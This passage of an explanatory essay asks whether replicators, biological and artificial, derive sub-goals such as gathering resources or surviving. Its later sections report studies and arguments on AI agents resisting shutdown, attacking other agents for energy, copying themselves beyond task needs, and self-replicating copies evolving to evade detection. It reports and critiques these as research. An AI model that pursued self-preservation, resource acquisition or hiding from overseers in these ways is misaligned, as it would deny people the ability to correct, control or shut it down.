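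Nobody knows whether these proteins also sense anything. Researchers have not identified the host and have never seen *Sukunaarchaeum* under a microscope. The biologist Puri López-García told Quanta Magazine that some of the unfamiliar genes might be metabolic genes that have changed too much to recognise.

Other parasites also keep or gain genes for interacting with their hosts. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* notes that these genes sometimes multiply in parasites and symbionts while the rest of the genome shrinks, although the losses are usually much larger than the gains.

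### Symbionts that feed their hosts

Some bacteria that live inside insects have genomes about as small as that of *Sukunaarchaeum* but have kept different genes. *Sulcia*, which lives in leafhoppers, has 193 protein-coding genes in the strains that *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* describes. Of these, 43 are for making eight of the ten amino acids that the insect needs but cannot produce, and only three are for copying and repairing DNA.

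Selection for copying preserves these bacteria's genes for feeding their insect host because the bacteria pass from mother to offspring. If a leafhopper's bacteria stop making amino acids, the leafhopper has fewer young, and its bacteria have fewer places to live. Feeding the host is therefore a functional sub-goal of the bacteria. The bacteria can lose some of their own genes for copying because the host can help with it.

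Many of these symbionts have also lost regulators. *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids and descends from a relative of *E. coli*, has very few left. In the early 2000s, Nancy Moran's group heated aphids and changed the amino acids in their diet. Relatively few *Buchnera* genes changed activity in response, and most changes were small.

The theory predicts this for a cell in stable surroundings, but symbionts also lose useful genes by chance. Only a small number of bacteria pass from an aphid to each of its young, and in such small groups a slightly harmful mutation can spread by luck. The loss of a regulator in *Buchnera* therefore doesn't prove that the regulator had stopped being useful.

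### Counting regulators and sensors across bacteria

Comparing many species helps with this problem because the comparison includes bacteria that live in large populations outside any host. In 2003, Erik van Nimwegen found that the number of gene regulators in bacteria rises roughly with the square of the total number of genes, so a genome with twice as many genes has about four times as many regulators.

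*E. coli* has about 4,300 genes and 300 regulators. For a genome of G genes, the rule gives

regulators ≈ 300 × (G / 4,300)²

The rule predicts roughly 990 regulators for the soil bacterium *Streptomyces coelicolor*, which has about 7,800 genes. The team that sequenced its genome counted 965. For JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes, the rule predicts about four regulators, not far from the nine regulation genes it has.

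The number of signalling proteins a species has is related to its habitat as well as its genome size. In 2005 Michael Galperin counted these proteins, which include the receptors that guide chemotaxis, in more than 150 genomes. The total again rose roughly with the square of genome size, so he scored each species on how many it had relative to its genome size. He jokingly called this score "bacterial IQ". It tended to be low in parasites and other species from stable habitats and high in bacteria from changeable ones.

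These counts fit the idea that varied surroundings favour sensing, but they are correlations. A changeable habitat may favour more sensors directly. It may also favour more ways to feed and survive, each of which needs a regulator to switch it on at the right time. Either way, a bacterium in a constant habitat would end up with few sensors and regulators.

### Viroids and viruses

Viroids are even simpler than *Sukunaarchaeum*, whether they lost functions or never had them. They are loops of RNA that infect plants and encode no proteins. The viroid that causes potato spindle tuber disease has about 359 nucleotides. The plant's enzymes copy it because of its shape and sequence, much as the replicase in Spiegelman's test tube copied viral RNA. No one has found a viroid that senses conditions and changes its behaviour to leave more copies.

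Some viruses of bacteria can do this. In 2017 Rotem Sorek's group in Israel described a virus called phi3T, which infects the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. After entering a cell, phi3T can either multiply and kill it, or insert its DNA into the cell's genome and lie dormant. The choice depends on a chemical signal:

1. Infected cells release a short chain of six amino acids, which the virus encodes.
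2. In a newly infected cell, the virus makes a receptor protein. If there is little signal around, the receptor switches on a viral gene that leads to killing the cell.
3. If many cells have recently been infected, the signal builds up, enters the cell and binds to the receptor. The receptor can then no longer switch on that gene, and the virus is more likely to become dormant.

When the researchers added an artificial version of the signal, more of the viruses became dormant. Genetically identical viruses therefore behave differently depending on the signal, which is half of the test for step 3. Dormancy probably helps the virus because a high level of signal means most nearby cells are already infected or dead. New viruses would have few cells to infect, while a dormant virus multiplies whenever its host divides.

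The phi3T genome has roughly 130,000 base pairs, about half as many as that of *Sukunaarchaeum*, and the genes for this response take up only a small part of it. The virus has room for them partly because it relies on its host for the constructor, which requires many genes. Viroids also rely on their hosts for almost everything, but they do not make proteins, which phi3T uses for sensing.

### Four replicators compared

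The table compares the minimal cell with *E. coli* and with the digital replicators and RNA from earlier sections. The last row gives the highest of the four steps of adaptation that researchers have clearly established for each.

| | Digital replicator | Evolving RNA | Minimal cell | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 80 instructions for Tierra's ancestor, 15 to 100 for many in Avida | About 2,040 nucleotides for Ichihashi's host RNA | 531,000 base pairs, 473 genes | About 4.6 million base pairs, 4,300 genes |
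| Energy source | Processor time | Energy-rich nucleotides and other molecules in the mixture | Glucose | Many sugars, amino acids and other foods |
| What the host or experimenter supplies | The computer, which carries out every instruction | Nucleotides, protein-making machinery, droplets and stirring | Almost all small molecules, warmth and fresh broth | In nature, a gut with food in it |
| Sensors | A search for markers in Tierra, ready-made sensing instructions in Avida | None known | Nine regulation genes, whose role in sensing is unclear | Five types of chemotaxis receptor and many gene switches |
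| Memory within a lifetime | Stored numbers | None known | None known | Methyl groups for seconds, leftover proteins for a few generations |
| Highest step | 2 in Tierra, 4 in Avida | 2 | 1 since it lost its genes | 3 |

Genome length is a poor predictor of how well a replicator can adapt. For example, the phage phi3T responds to a cue even though its genome is a quarter as long as the minimal cell's.

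Copying accuracy matters more, because it determines whether a lineage can keep a sensor. At the accuracy of QT45, the small RNA enzyme, a sequence that copied itself ten times as fast as its mutants could persist only if it were no longer than about 39 nucleotides, which is shorter than QT45. The minimal cell copies so much more accurately that it could carry many more genes than it has.

The number of mutations a first working sensor would take also matters. Avida programs need only one, and *E. coli* can reuse its existing signalling proteins. The minimal cell can make proteins but has few spare genes to adapt for a new purpose. It also grows in a pure culture, so it cannot pick up genes from other species as bacteria often do in nature. Evolving RNA has even less to start from.

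The surroundings probably explain most of the difference between the minimal cell and *E. coli*. The minimal cell has the machinery to build a sensor and copies itself accurately enough to keep one, but a sensor would have been of little use in the broth. *E. coli*'s ancestors lived where food came and went, and they had billions of years to evolve responses, compared with 300 days for the minimal cell.

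## Would a replicator that can plan derive sub-goals from replication alone?

The programs, molecules and cells described so far got their sub-goals through selection among their ancestors. A planning replicator, which represents making more copies of itself as its goal, could work out a useful sub-goal before making its first copy. It would have a reason to do so whenever taking an intermediate step first would lead to more copies than replicating immediately.

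### Copy now or gather first

Suppose a replicator can copy itself at every step, so the number of units doubles each time. It can instead spend the first step gathering resources that it and all its descendants can use, after which the number triples at every step. After T steps, the first plan gives 2^T units and the second gives 3^(T−1).

Immediate copying leads by 4 units to 3 after two steps, but gathering resources first leads by 9 to 8 after three steps and by 19,683 to 1,024 after ten. A planner that expects at least three steps will therefore gather first, although its goal does not include resources.

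If each further step of gathering raises the multiplier by one more, k steps of gathering lead to (2 + k)^(T − k) units:

| Steps spent gathering | Units after 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 19,683 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 25 | 78,125 |
| 4 | – | – | 6 | 46,656 |

With ten steps available, the planner should gather for three and copy for seven. More gathering than that would leave it with fewer copies.

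A blind replicator cannot do this calculation. It needs a mutation that happens to make it gather first, and the mutants then fall behind for two steps before they pull ahead. If one unit in a million has the mutation at the start, mutants outnumber the others from step 37. That is quick, but the mutation must first occur and the mutants must survive their slow start.

The result also depends on who benefits from gathering. If every new unit has to gather for itself, it takes two steps to triple, which is about 1.73-fold growth per step, so doubling every step is faster. If the resources also reach units that did not gather, those units triple without losing a step, so selection does not favour gathering. A planner whose goal is more copies in total would still gather, because copies made by any unit count towards that goal.

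Planning can lead a replicator and all its copies to make the same mistake, for example if they all wrongly expect gathering to triple their growth. A varied population of blind replicators would probably include some that did not gather.

### From one goal to many

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would have reasons to adopt the same sub-goals. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to avoid destruction if it predicts that fewer paperclips would exist without it. It also has reasons to acquire resources and to keep its present goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that nobody has to program these aims, because destruction would end a system's progress towards almost any objective.

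Nick Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would be useful for many final goals and in many situations, so intelligent agents will often pursue them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, which changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent values each region's final state separately, adds up the values and chooses the plan with the highest total.

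Their main result concerns a region whose state makes no difference to the agent. Suppose it can collect resources there without any lasting cost, as when solar panels pay back the energy that went into making them. Suppose also that these resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as

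U > u + Δ

Here U is the value the agent can achieve elsewhere with the extra resources, u is the best it can achieve there without them, and Δ is the most the region's own state can matter to the agent.

In one example, the universe consists of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside a certain region. If each 1 stands for a copy of the agent, this is a planning replicator. With ten 0s outside the region and nothing else to burn, it can burn five of them and turn the other five into copies. If it can also burn ten bits inside the region, it burns all ten of those to make ten copies.

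Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistically good at finding the best plan. The agent also exists outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's death only crudely. This matters for a replicator because its body and copies use the same matter and energy as everything else.

### What the later theorems assume

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different kind of result, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Their agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. The theorems compare actions across every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Roughly, if one action leaves the agent with more options than another, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second.

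For example, suppose staying switched on lets an agent choose among three outcomes, while shutting down leads to a fourth. If the four outcomes have different rewards and every ranking of them is equally likely, the best outcome requires staying on in three cases out of four.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. He considers any agent that maximises expected utility, its average satisfaction weighted by probability, and assumes that its goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proves three results about a choice between two options:

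- If the first option lets the agent do everything the second does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first.
- If the first widens the range in every direction, as money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.
- If the first offers more only after relabelling the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not necessarily more likely.

Survival fits the first result, and usually the second, if an agent that stays alive can always do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. But real options usually open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney's definitions often give no ranking of the options.

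These theorems predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals are unknown. A planning replicator's goal is known, so a direct calculation like the one in the table gives a better prediction. The result can differ from what a general preference for power would predict. With two steps left, for example, gathering would improve the replicator's position but leave it with fewer copies.

### What the critics dispute

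Thorstad argues that defenders of the thesis infer too quickly that agents will do what would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals as a whole.

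This is a strong objection to predictions about agents in general, but it barely applies to a planner that truly has only one drive. Such an agent has no other goal to restrain it, so if it predicts that robbing a bank would lead to more copies, even allowing for the risk of being caught, it will rob the bank. The objection does make it less likely that any actual AI system is such an agent.

Thorstad also distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. Having a single goal does not determine how much power an agent would want. A replicator that wanted exactly ten copies might need very little, while one that wanted as many as possible would keep acquiring resources until acquiring more would reduce the number of copies it could make.

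He raises two further problems for Turner and colleagues' theorems. First, suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can only do harmless things such as count sheep. Because Dreamland offers many options, the theorems would imply that most agents tend to go there. If that seems wrong because the agent would regard all those states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour. Second, an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if someone shuffled them is weak evidence of what it will do.

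Neither problem affects the example of copying and gathering, which relies on a particular goal and the growth rates. Its weakness is that those rates may be unrealistic.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the thesis with decision theory. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some sub-goals are convergent, but not power. Gallow also warns that if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. His second result, for instance, implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain more power.

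*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty for Bostrom's argument, which depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The paper argues that two leading accounts of promotion do not support his conclusions about danger. The planning replicator avoids part of this difficulty by definition, since it chooses actions by their expected effect on the number of copies. However, "the number of copies" can be defined in several ways, which lead to different behaviour.

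### Which copies count, and when?

In the first example, a planner that maximises the number of copies at a deadline gathers if it has three steps or more. For a planner that maximises the sum of the copies existing at each step, immediate copying is still ahead after three steps, by 14 to 13, but gathering leads after four, by 40 to 30. If this planner discounts the future so heavily that a copy is worth less than a quarter as much with each step of delay, it should copy immediately, however many steps it has.

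Risk makes a larger difference. If gathering might destroy the original unit before it has made any copies, a planner with ten steps that maximises the expected number of copies would accept any risk up to about 95%, because a 5.3% chance of 19,683 units gives more units on average than a guaranteed 1,024.

Selection does not reward this kind of gambling over the long run. In the two-state world described earlier, individuals leave four copies if their type matches the state and none otherwise. If state A comes up 60% of the time, a planner that maximises the expected number of copies makes only type A. Its lineage grows 2.4-fold per generation on average, but has only about a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations. Selection favours a lineage that splits its offspring 60/40, which grows more slowly on average but survives. A planner that maximises long-run growth would choose the same split.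 Two replicators with the goal of making more copies can therefore plan very differently, depending on whether they maximise the expected number or long-run growth.

The planner also has to decide whether its copies must share its goal, since a copy that loses the goal may make no further copies. If each unit makes one copy per step, and one copy in ten loses the goal and never copies itself, a single unit grows to about 680 units after ten steps, instead of the 1,024 it would reach if every copy kept the goal. A planner that wanted the highest number would have a reason to check its copies for errors, unless the checks slowed it down too much.

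Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rational agents must preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to do something its goal requires. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the paper suggests that AI systems may judge future events by their current values, as people roughly do, and so would resist changes to those values. Another describes the disagreement as "a debate over words".

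The timing problem seems less serious for copying. A parent that makes a copy with a different goal still has its own goal, and the copy may be a poor one by that goal's standard. So an agent may have a reason to pass its goal on accurately even if it has no reason to preserve that goal in itself.

A replicator's sub-goals depend on whether its goal is more copies of the same program, whichever unit makes them, or more descendants of its own. If all units aim for more copies of the program, they have no reason to compete over which of them uses a free block of memory. A unit might even delete itself if that made room for two others, so individual survival is not always a sub-goal. If each unit aims for more descendants of its own, identical units have conflicting goals and could come to exploit each other, as the programs in Tierra did without planning.

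### What language-model agents have done

Language models can plan, so researchers have used them to look for survival and replication in agents that nobody told to survive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (August 2025), Masumori and Ikegami put agents based on eight models on a 30-by-30 grid in a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic foraging simulation. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died.

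In the reproduction experiment, agents could spend 150 units to create an offspring. Food was plentiful, agents could not attack or share, and all of them ran on GPT-4o-mini. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but a substantial minority saved much more before reproducing.

The agents were not told to reproduce, but the prompt listed reproduction among their possible actions and their status reports included their descendants. Even an agent that picked actions at random would sometimes reproduce once it had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but reported no similar comparison for reproduction. Another useful test would have been to give the action a meaningless name and see whether agents still chose it.

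In a larger simulation that allowed sharing and attacks, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and rarely shared. In a harsher test, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either could share energy or kill the other and take its energy. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that it would die soon after entering the zone.

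| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Obeyed the order despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

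Only GPT-4o attacked in more than 80% of trials, with a rate of 83%, and five of the eight models never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game reduced its rate to 17%.

The results also do not point to a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away when close to death, yet mostly avoided the poison. Refusing to cross may not show that an agent put survival above its task, since an agent that dies on the way cannot fetch the treasure. The agents that always obeyed got only about half as far north as agents with a safe path.

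Another 2025 study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents managing a computing service would copy themselves under pressure, either from a changing workload or from a threat of termination. The study counted copies beyond what the task needed, and more than half of the 21 models exceeded its threshold for risky behaviour. However, the agents' assigned goal was to keep a service running, and adding copies is an ordinary way to do that. Replication was therefore at least partly a sub-goal, whereas a single-drive replicator would have it as its final goal.

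Neither study tests what follows from replication alone, because the models had learned from human writing before the experiments began. Human writing often describes people who avoid death, have children, share food and fight over it. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to survival strategies in that writing. An agent might attack because it has worked out that it needs energy, or because characters in similar stories attack.

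Giving a language model the single goal of copying itself would not solve this problem. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds, although the stated goal included no moral limits. A proper test would need a planner that had learned how its world worked without learning from people or other evolved creatures what to want.

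The ability to replicate is also different from a drive to do so. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tested models on separate skills that replication would require, and they did well on many but not all. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported for Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models could already complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. More capable models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match the more capable ones by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. These tests measure what models can do, so they provide no evidence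 that a model would start copying itself unprompted.

### Could selection create the drive without planning?

AI systems might come to behave as if they wanted to replicate even if none of them planned to, because natural selection could act on them. Dan Hendrycks made a broad version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he predicts that competition will favour selfish AI systems.

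Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* that the development of AI is more like domestication. People choose which systems to build, run and copy, and they may prefer obedient ones, as breeders often prefer docile animals. People can then run millions of copies of a useful system that has no tendency to copy itself. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could evolve dangerous traits if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will keep control of the copying.

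Zhou and Freeman's findings make the feral case more plausible. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that their hypothetical replicators would be hard to shut down because they have no central off switch, and that Anthropic recommended preparing for a world in which they are "here to stay". If defenders removed every copy they could find, variants that were harder to find would become more common. Avoiding detection would then be a functional sub-goal, whether or not any copy represented it as an aim.

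Selection would still need inherited variation. This may be scarce because computers can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without error. Even with variation, change could be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If the population doubled every three days, a variant that grew 10% faster would take about 300 days to go from one copy in 1,000 to half the population. The replicators would run out of devices long before then, and the speed of selection would after that depend on how quickly new copies replaced those that disappeared.

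Variation arises more easily in agents that consist mainly of text. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes agents that are defined by a few text files and rely on a language model running elsewhere. The post does not treat them as a likely threat to human existence, but warns that evolution could make the problem escalate quickly once such agents began to spread. If an agent can edit its own files, its copies can inherit the edits. An edit the agent made for some other purpose might also lead to more copies, and selection would then preserve it.

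In Tierra and Avida, new behaviour had to evolve from instructions that did not already produce it. With a language model, a small change in the text might bring out a survival strategy the model had already learned from people. Such drives could therefore evolve much faster than in a blind replicator, but selection would be only part of the cause, so this would not be a clean case of selection without planning.

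## Are the sub-goals of an evolved replicator really goals?

Finding food, capturing processor time and avoiding detection can all be functional sub-goals, because they are effects of evolved traits that helped ancestors leave more copies. No agreed theory settles whether they are also goals in the ordinary sense. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, and notes that biology has no widely accepted theory of agency.

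An *E. coli* cell swims towards a sugar that fits its receptors but that it cannot digest. The swimming uses energy and brings no food. An observer might say that the cell's goal is the sugar, food, survival or reproduction, or that it has no goal.

### Goals and functions

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of organisms, to separate it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) compares two later accounts. For the biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed if an inherited program guides it to an end point. The philosopher Ernest Nagel instead defined goal-directedness by behaviour, as a system's ability to reach the same end by different routes and correct for disturbances on the way.

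The swimming probably counts as goal-directed on both accounts, but its goal is harder to identify. Okasha argues that behaviour alone doesn't settle this. He discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. The plankton respond to light, but they probably benefit by avoiding predators. Similarly, *E. coli* responds to molecules on its receptors and usually benefits by getting food, but the indigestible sugar triggers the response without providing any.

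### Self-perpetuation as the only goal

Omohundro and Bostrom treat survival as a sub-goal that serves some other final goal. In *There is only one goal or drive*, Freestone argues instead that self-perpetuation is the final goal, for both organisms and AI systems, and that everything else an organism does derives from it. Freestone's reasons are that a thing has to last long enough to pursue any goal, and that things that fail to perpetuate themselves disappear.

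Freestone thinks that even this goal is, strictly speaking, an illusion. A future state cannot cause a present action, and he doubts that a representation of one can either, since the state does not yet exist. In his view, selection has simply removed the organisms whose behaviour did not help them persist.

This explains why *E. coli* responds to sugars, but it does not predict what the cell will do near the decoy. If the cell keeps swimming towards it, the behaviour can be explained as left over from its ancestors' success, and if it stops, as saving energy to survive. Freestone admits that his central claim is tautological, so nothing the cell does could count against it.

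The step from precondition to goal is also doubtful. Something can be necessary for reaching a goal without being the goal, as fuel is for a car trip. Freestone concedes that an AI system could put all its resources into a doomed project and then shut down, so a system can pursue something other than self-perpetuation for a while. He also uses "self-perpetuation" for both the survival of the body within a lifetime and the survival of the genes in the long run. These can conflict, as in Pacific salmon, which die after spawning.

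### Carrying out adaptations

In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They argued, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that natural selection can only preserve traits that worked for an organism's ancestors, and cannot fit an individual's behaviour to a specific situation.

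Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses human taste buds to argue that adaptations do not themselves pursue fitness. When sugar and fat were scarce, a taste for them led people to the calories they needed. Both are now cheap, but the taste has not changed. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too much would start to prefer lettuce to cheeseburgers. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a cross-head screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a different screw because its purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the tool.

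This position fits the decoy well. The sugar acts on the receptors just as real food would, so the cell swims towards it. According to Egbert and colleagues, Adler also found that chemicals with similar structures compete with each other as attractants, while unrelated ones do not, as one would expect if the response depends on which receptor a chemical fits, not on whether it feeds the cell.

A critic could object that this confuses how an organism works with why it works that way, since it makes sense to say that a chess program is trying to win even though it only executes instructions. But a typical chess program chooses moves by calculating a value for each position. *E. coli* calculates no comparable value for its number of descendants, or even for the food it is likely to reach.

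Some adaptations do produce goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* contrasts fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, with drives such as hunger, which an animal works out how to satisfy. Selection gave people hunger, but not the behaviour of opening a fridge to get cheese. So Tooby and Cosmides's argument rules out fitness as the goal that organisms pursue, but it doesn't rule out other goals, such as satisfying hunger.

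### When is it useful to talk about goals?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends taking the "intentional stance", describing a system as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps predict what it does. He sees no sharp line between a system that really has them and one that behaves as if it did.

If we say the cell wants food and mistakes the decoy for it, we correctly predict that the cell will approach the decoy. But we would also expect it to lose interest when no food comes, and it doesn't. Saying that the cell wants this kind of molecule on its receptors predicts both behaviours, but adds little to a description of the receptors.

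Talk of goals can also mislead. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which make detours around obstacles to reach their prey. They seem to plan the route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha defends a different use of goals, to explain why behaviour evolved. Biologists might say that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. The bees don't literally want this, and "goal" here means evolutionary function. Okasha calls this way of thinking "agential". He argues that it is more than a figure of speech because it assumes that the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits must all have evolved because they contributed to a single end, the organism's fitness.

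Unity of purpose can fail:

- In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry X-chromosome genes that stop them from making sperm with a Y chromosome. This helps the X chromosome spread but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm.
- A parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip. This helps the parasite get into a sheep, at the ant's expense.

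The *E. coli* cell in the example is unified in this sense, because its receptors, flagella and digestive enzymes all spread by helping cells like it to reproduce. So a biologist can treat it as an agent that has made a mistake. A *Bacillus subtilis* cell that carries the virus phi3T is less unified, since the viral genes can spread by killing it. A program that only copies itself is trivially unified, because it has no other traits that could conflict with copying.

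*Agential thinking* describes a dispute over this way of thinking. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who use it of "Darwinian paranoia", and Dennett replied that he had offered neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument. The decoy shows the risk of thinking this way. Calling the cell's approach to it a mistake draws attention to what the receptor evolved to do, but may also suggest that the cell could notice the mistake and correct it.

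### Agents that maintain themselves

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system is a network of processes that depend on each other and would run down separately.
- **Asymmetry.** The system itself changes how it interacts with its environment.
- **Normativity.** It does so according to a standard that comes from what it needs to keep going, so it can succeed or fail by that standard.

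A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the asymmetry condition, because the mother is the one acting. A Parkinson's tremor fails the normativity condition, because it does not respond to any need. A bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming meets all three conditions.

None of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency requires replication, so a sterile animal can be an agent. Replication is not enough for agency either. The ancestor program in Tierra copies itself, but it is probably not an agent, because the computer keeps it in existence and it does nothing to maintain itself. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tube also fails to meet the conditions.

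The decoy is an awkward case for this definition. *E. coli* maintains itself, but its receptors respond to the sugar whether or not the sugar feeds it. The definition requires the change in behaviour to help maintain the system, and swimming towards the decoy does not. Barandiaran and colleagues could count any response that usually helps, but whether a response usually helps would depend on other occasions or on the cell's ancestors, so the standard would no longer come only from the cell's present organisation.

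In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that biologists should treat bacteria as agents, although bacteria are "a long way from holding genuine intentions".

### Does evolution presuppose what it has to explain?

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) makes a related argument against treating evolution as the ultimate source of goals. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to maximise a numerical reward that an engineer defines. Some theories trace an animal's rewards to set points in its body, such as a healthy temperature, and explain the set points by evolution. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that evolution cannot explain agency, because it requires things that already survive and replicate, and an explanation of agency has to account for that self-persistence.

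One proposed starting point for goals is a chemical process that Deacon calls autogenesis. In the simplest model, catalysts produce each other, along with molecules that assemble into a container around them. The container stops the catalysts from drifting apart, and if it breaks, they can rebuild it. The system can succeed or fail at persisting, so it has a standard of its own before it has any genes.

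As Hamidi and Deacon say, selection needs replicators to act on. But we can explain why *E. coli* swims towards sugar without explaining how the first replicator arose. The explanation requires only that *E. coli* had ancestors on which selection could act. Similarly, a geologist can explain how a river cut a valley without explaining where the Earth's water came from.

Digital organisms also show that sub-goals can evolve in a replicator that does not maintain itself. Pontes's programs evolved the ability to learn what cues meant, even though a computer did all their maintenance. Hamidi and Deacon's argument is therefore stronger as an account of what makes something an agent than as an objection to functional sub-goals. They say they find nothing wrong with evolutionary theory.

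They also describe a bacterium's final goal as surviving long enough to replicate, which is a threshold to pass rather than a quantity to maximise. That may describe an individual fairly, but in a population with limited room, a faster copier replaces a slower one even though both pass the threshold. Hamidi and Deacon accept that such competition is one part of adaptation.

### Can sub-goals come apart from replication?

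A self-copying program may start "without further goals", but whether its descendants have further goals depends on what counts as a goal. If functional sub-goals count, the descendants have further goals as soon as they evolve to capture processor time. If only goals that the system represents count, they still have no further goals, but they do not have the goal of replicating either. Freestone counts all other goals as part of self-perpetuation, so by that definition no organism has further goals.

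Contraception is the standard example of a human sub-goal being separated from replication. Selection favoured a desire for sex because it led to children, and people now satisfy the desire while preventing that result. Contraception does not always reduce fitness, since parents with fewer children can give each of them more, but some people use it to have none. People who use contraception know what it does and plan accordingly, unlike the bacterium whose receptors are fooled by the decoy.

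A commenter on Freestone's post raises this objection. Freestone replies that if a large enough proportion of people separated sex from reproduction, humans would start to disappear. This is a claim about later populations and doesn't address what people want now. Selection could also take a long time. If half of a population had a tendency that reduced their number of children by 10%, and children always inherited it, the tendency would take about 44 generations, or roughly 1,100 years, to fall to 1% of the population. If the tendency were not inherited, selection would not remove it.

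An experimenter can find out what an individual is pursuing by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the individual still pursues it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses such a test for rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to dislike the food. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson classes the behaviour as habit. Okasha reports that, according to Dickinson, rats are capable of goal-directed action by this test and by a second, in which the experimenter checks whether the rat can learn that a different action now produces the food.

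| What happens when the outcome loses its value | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
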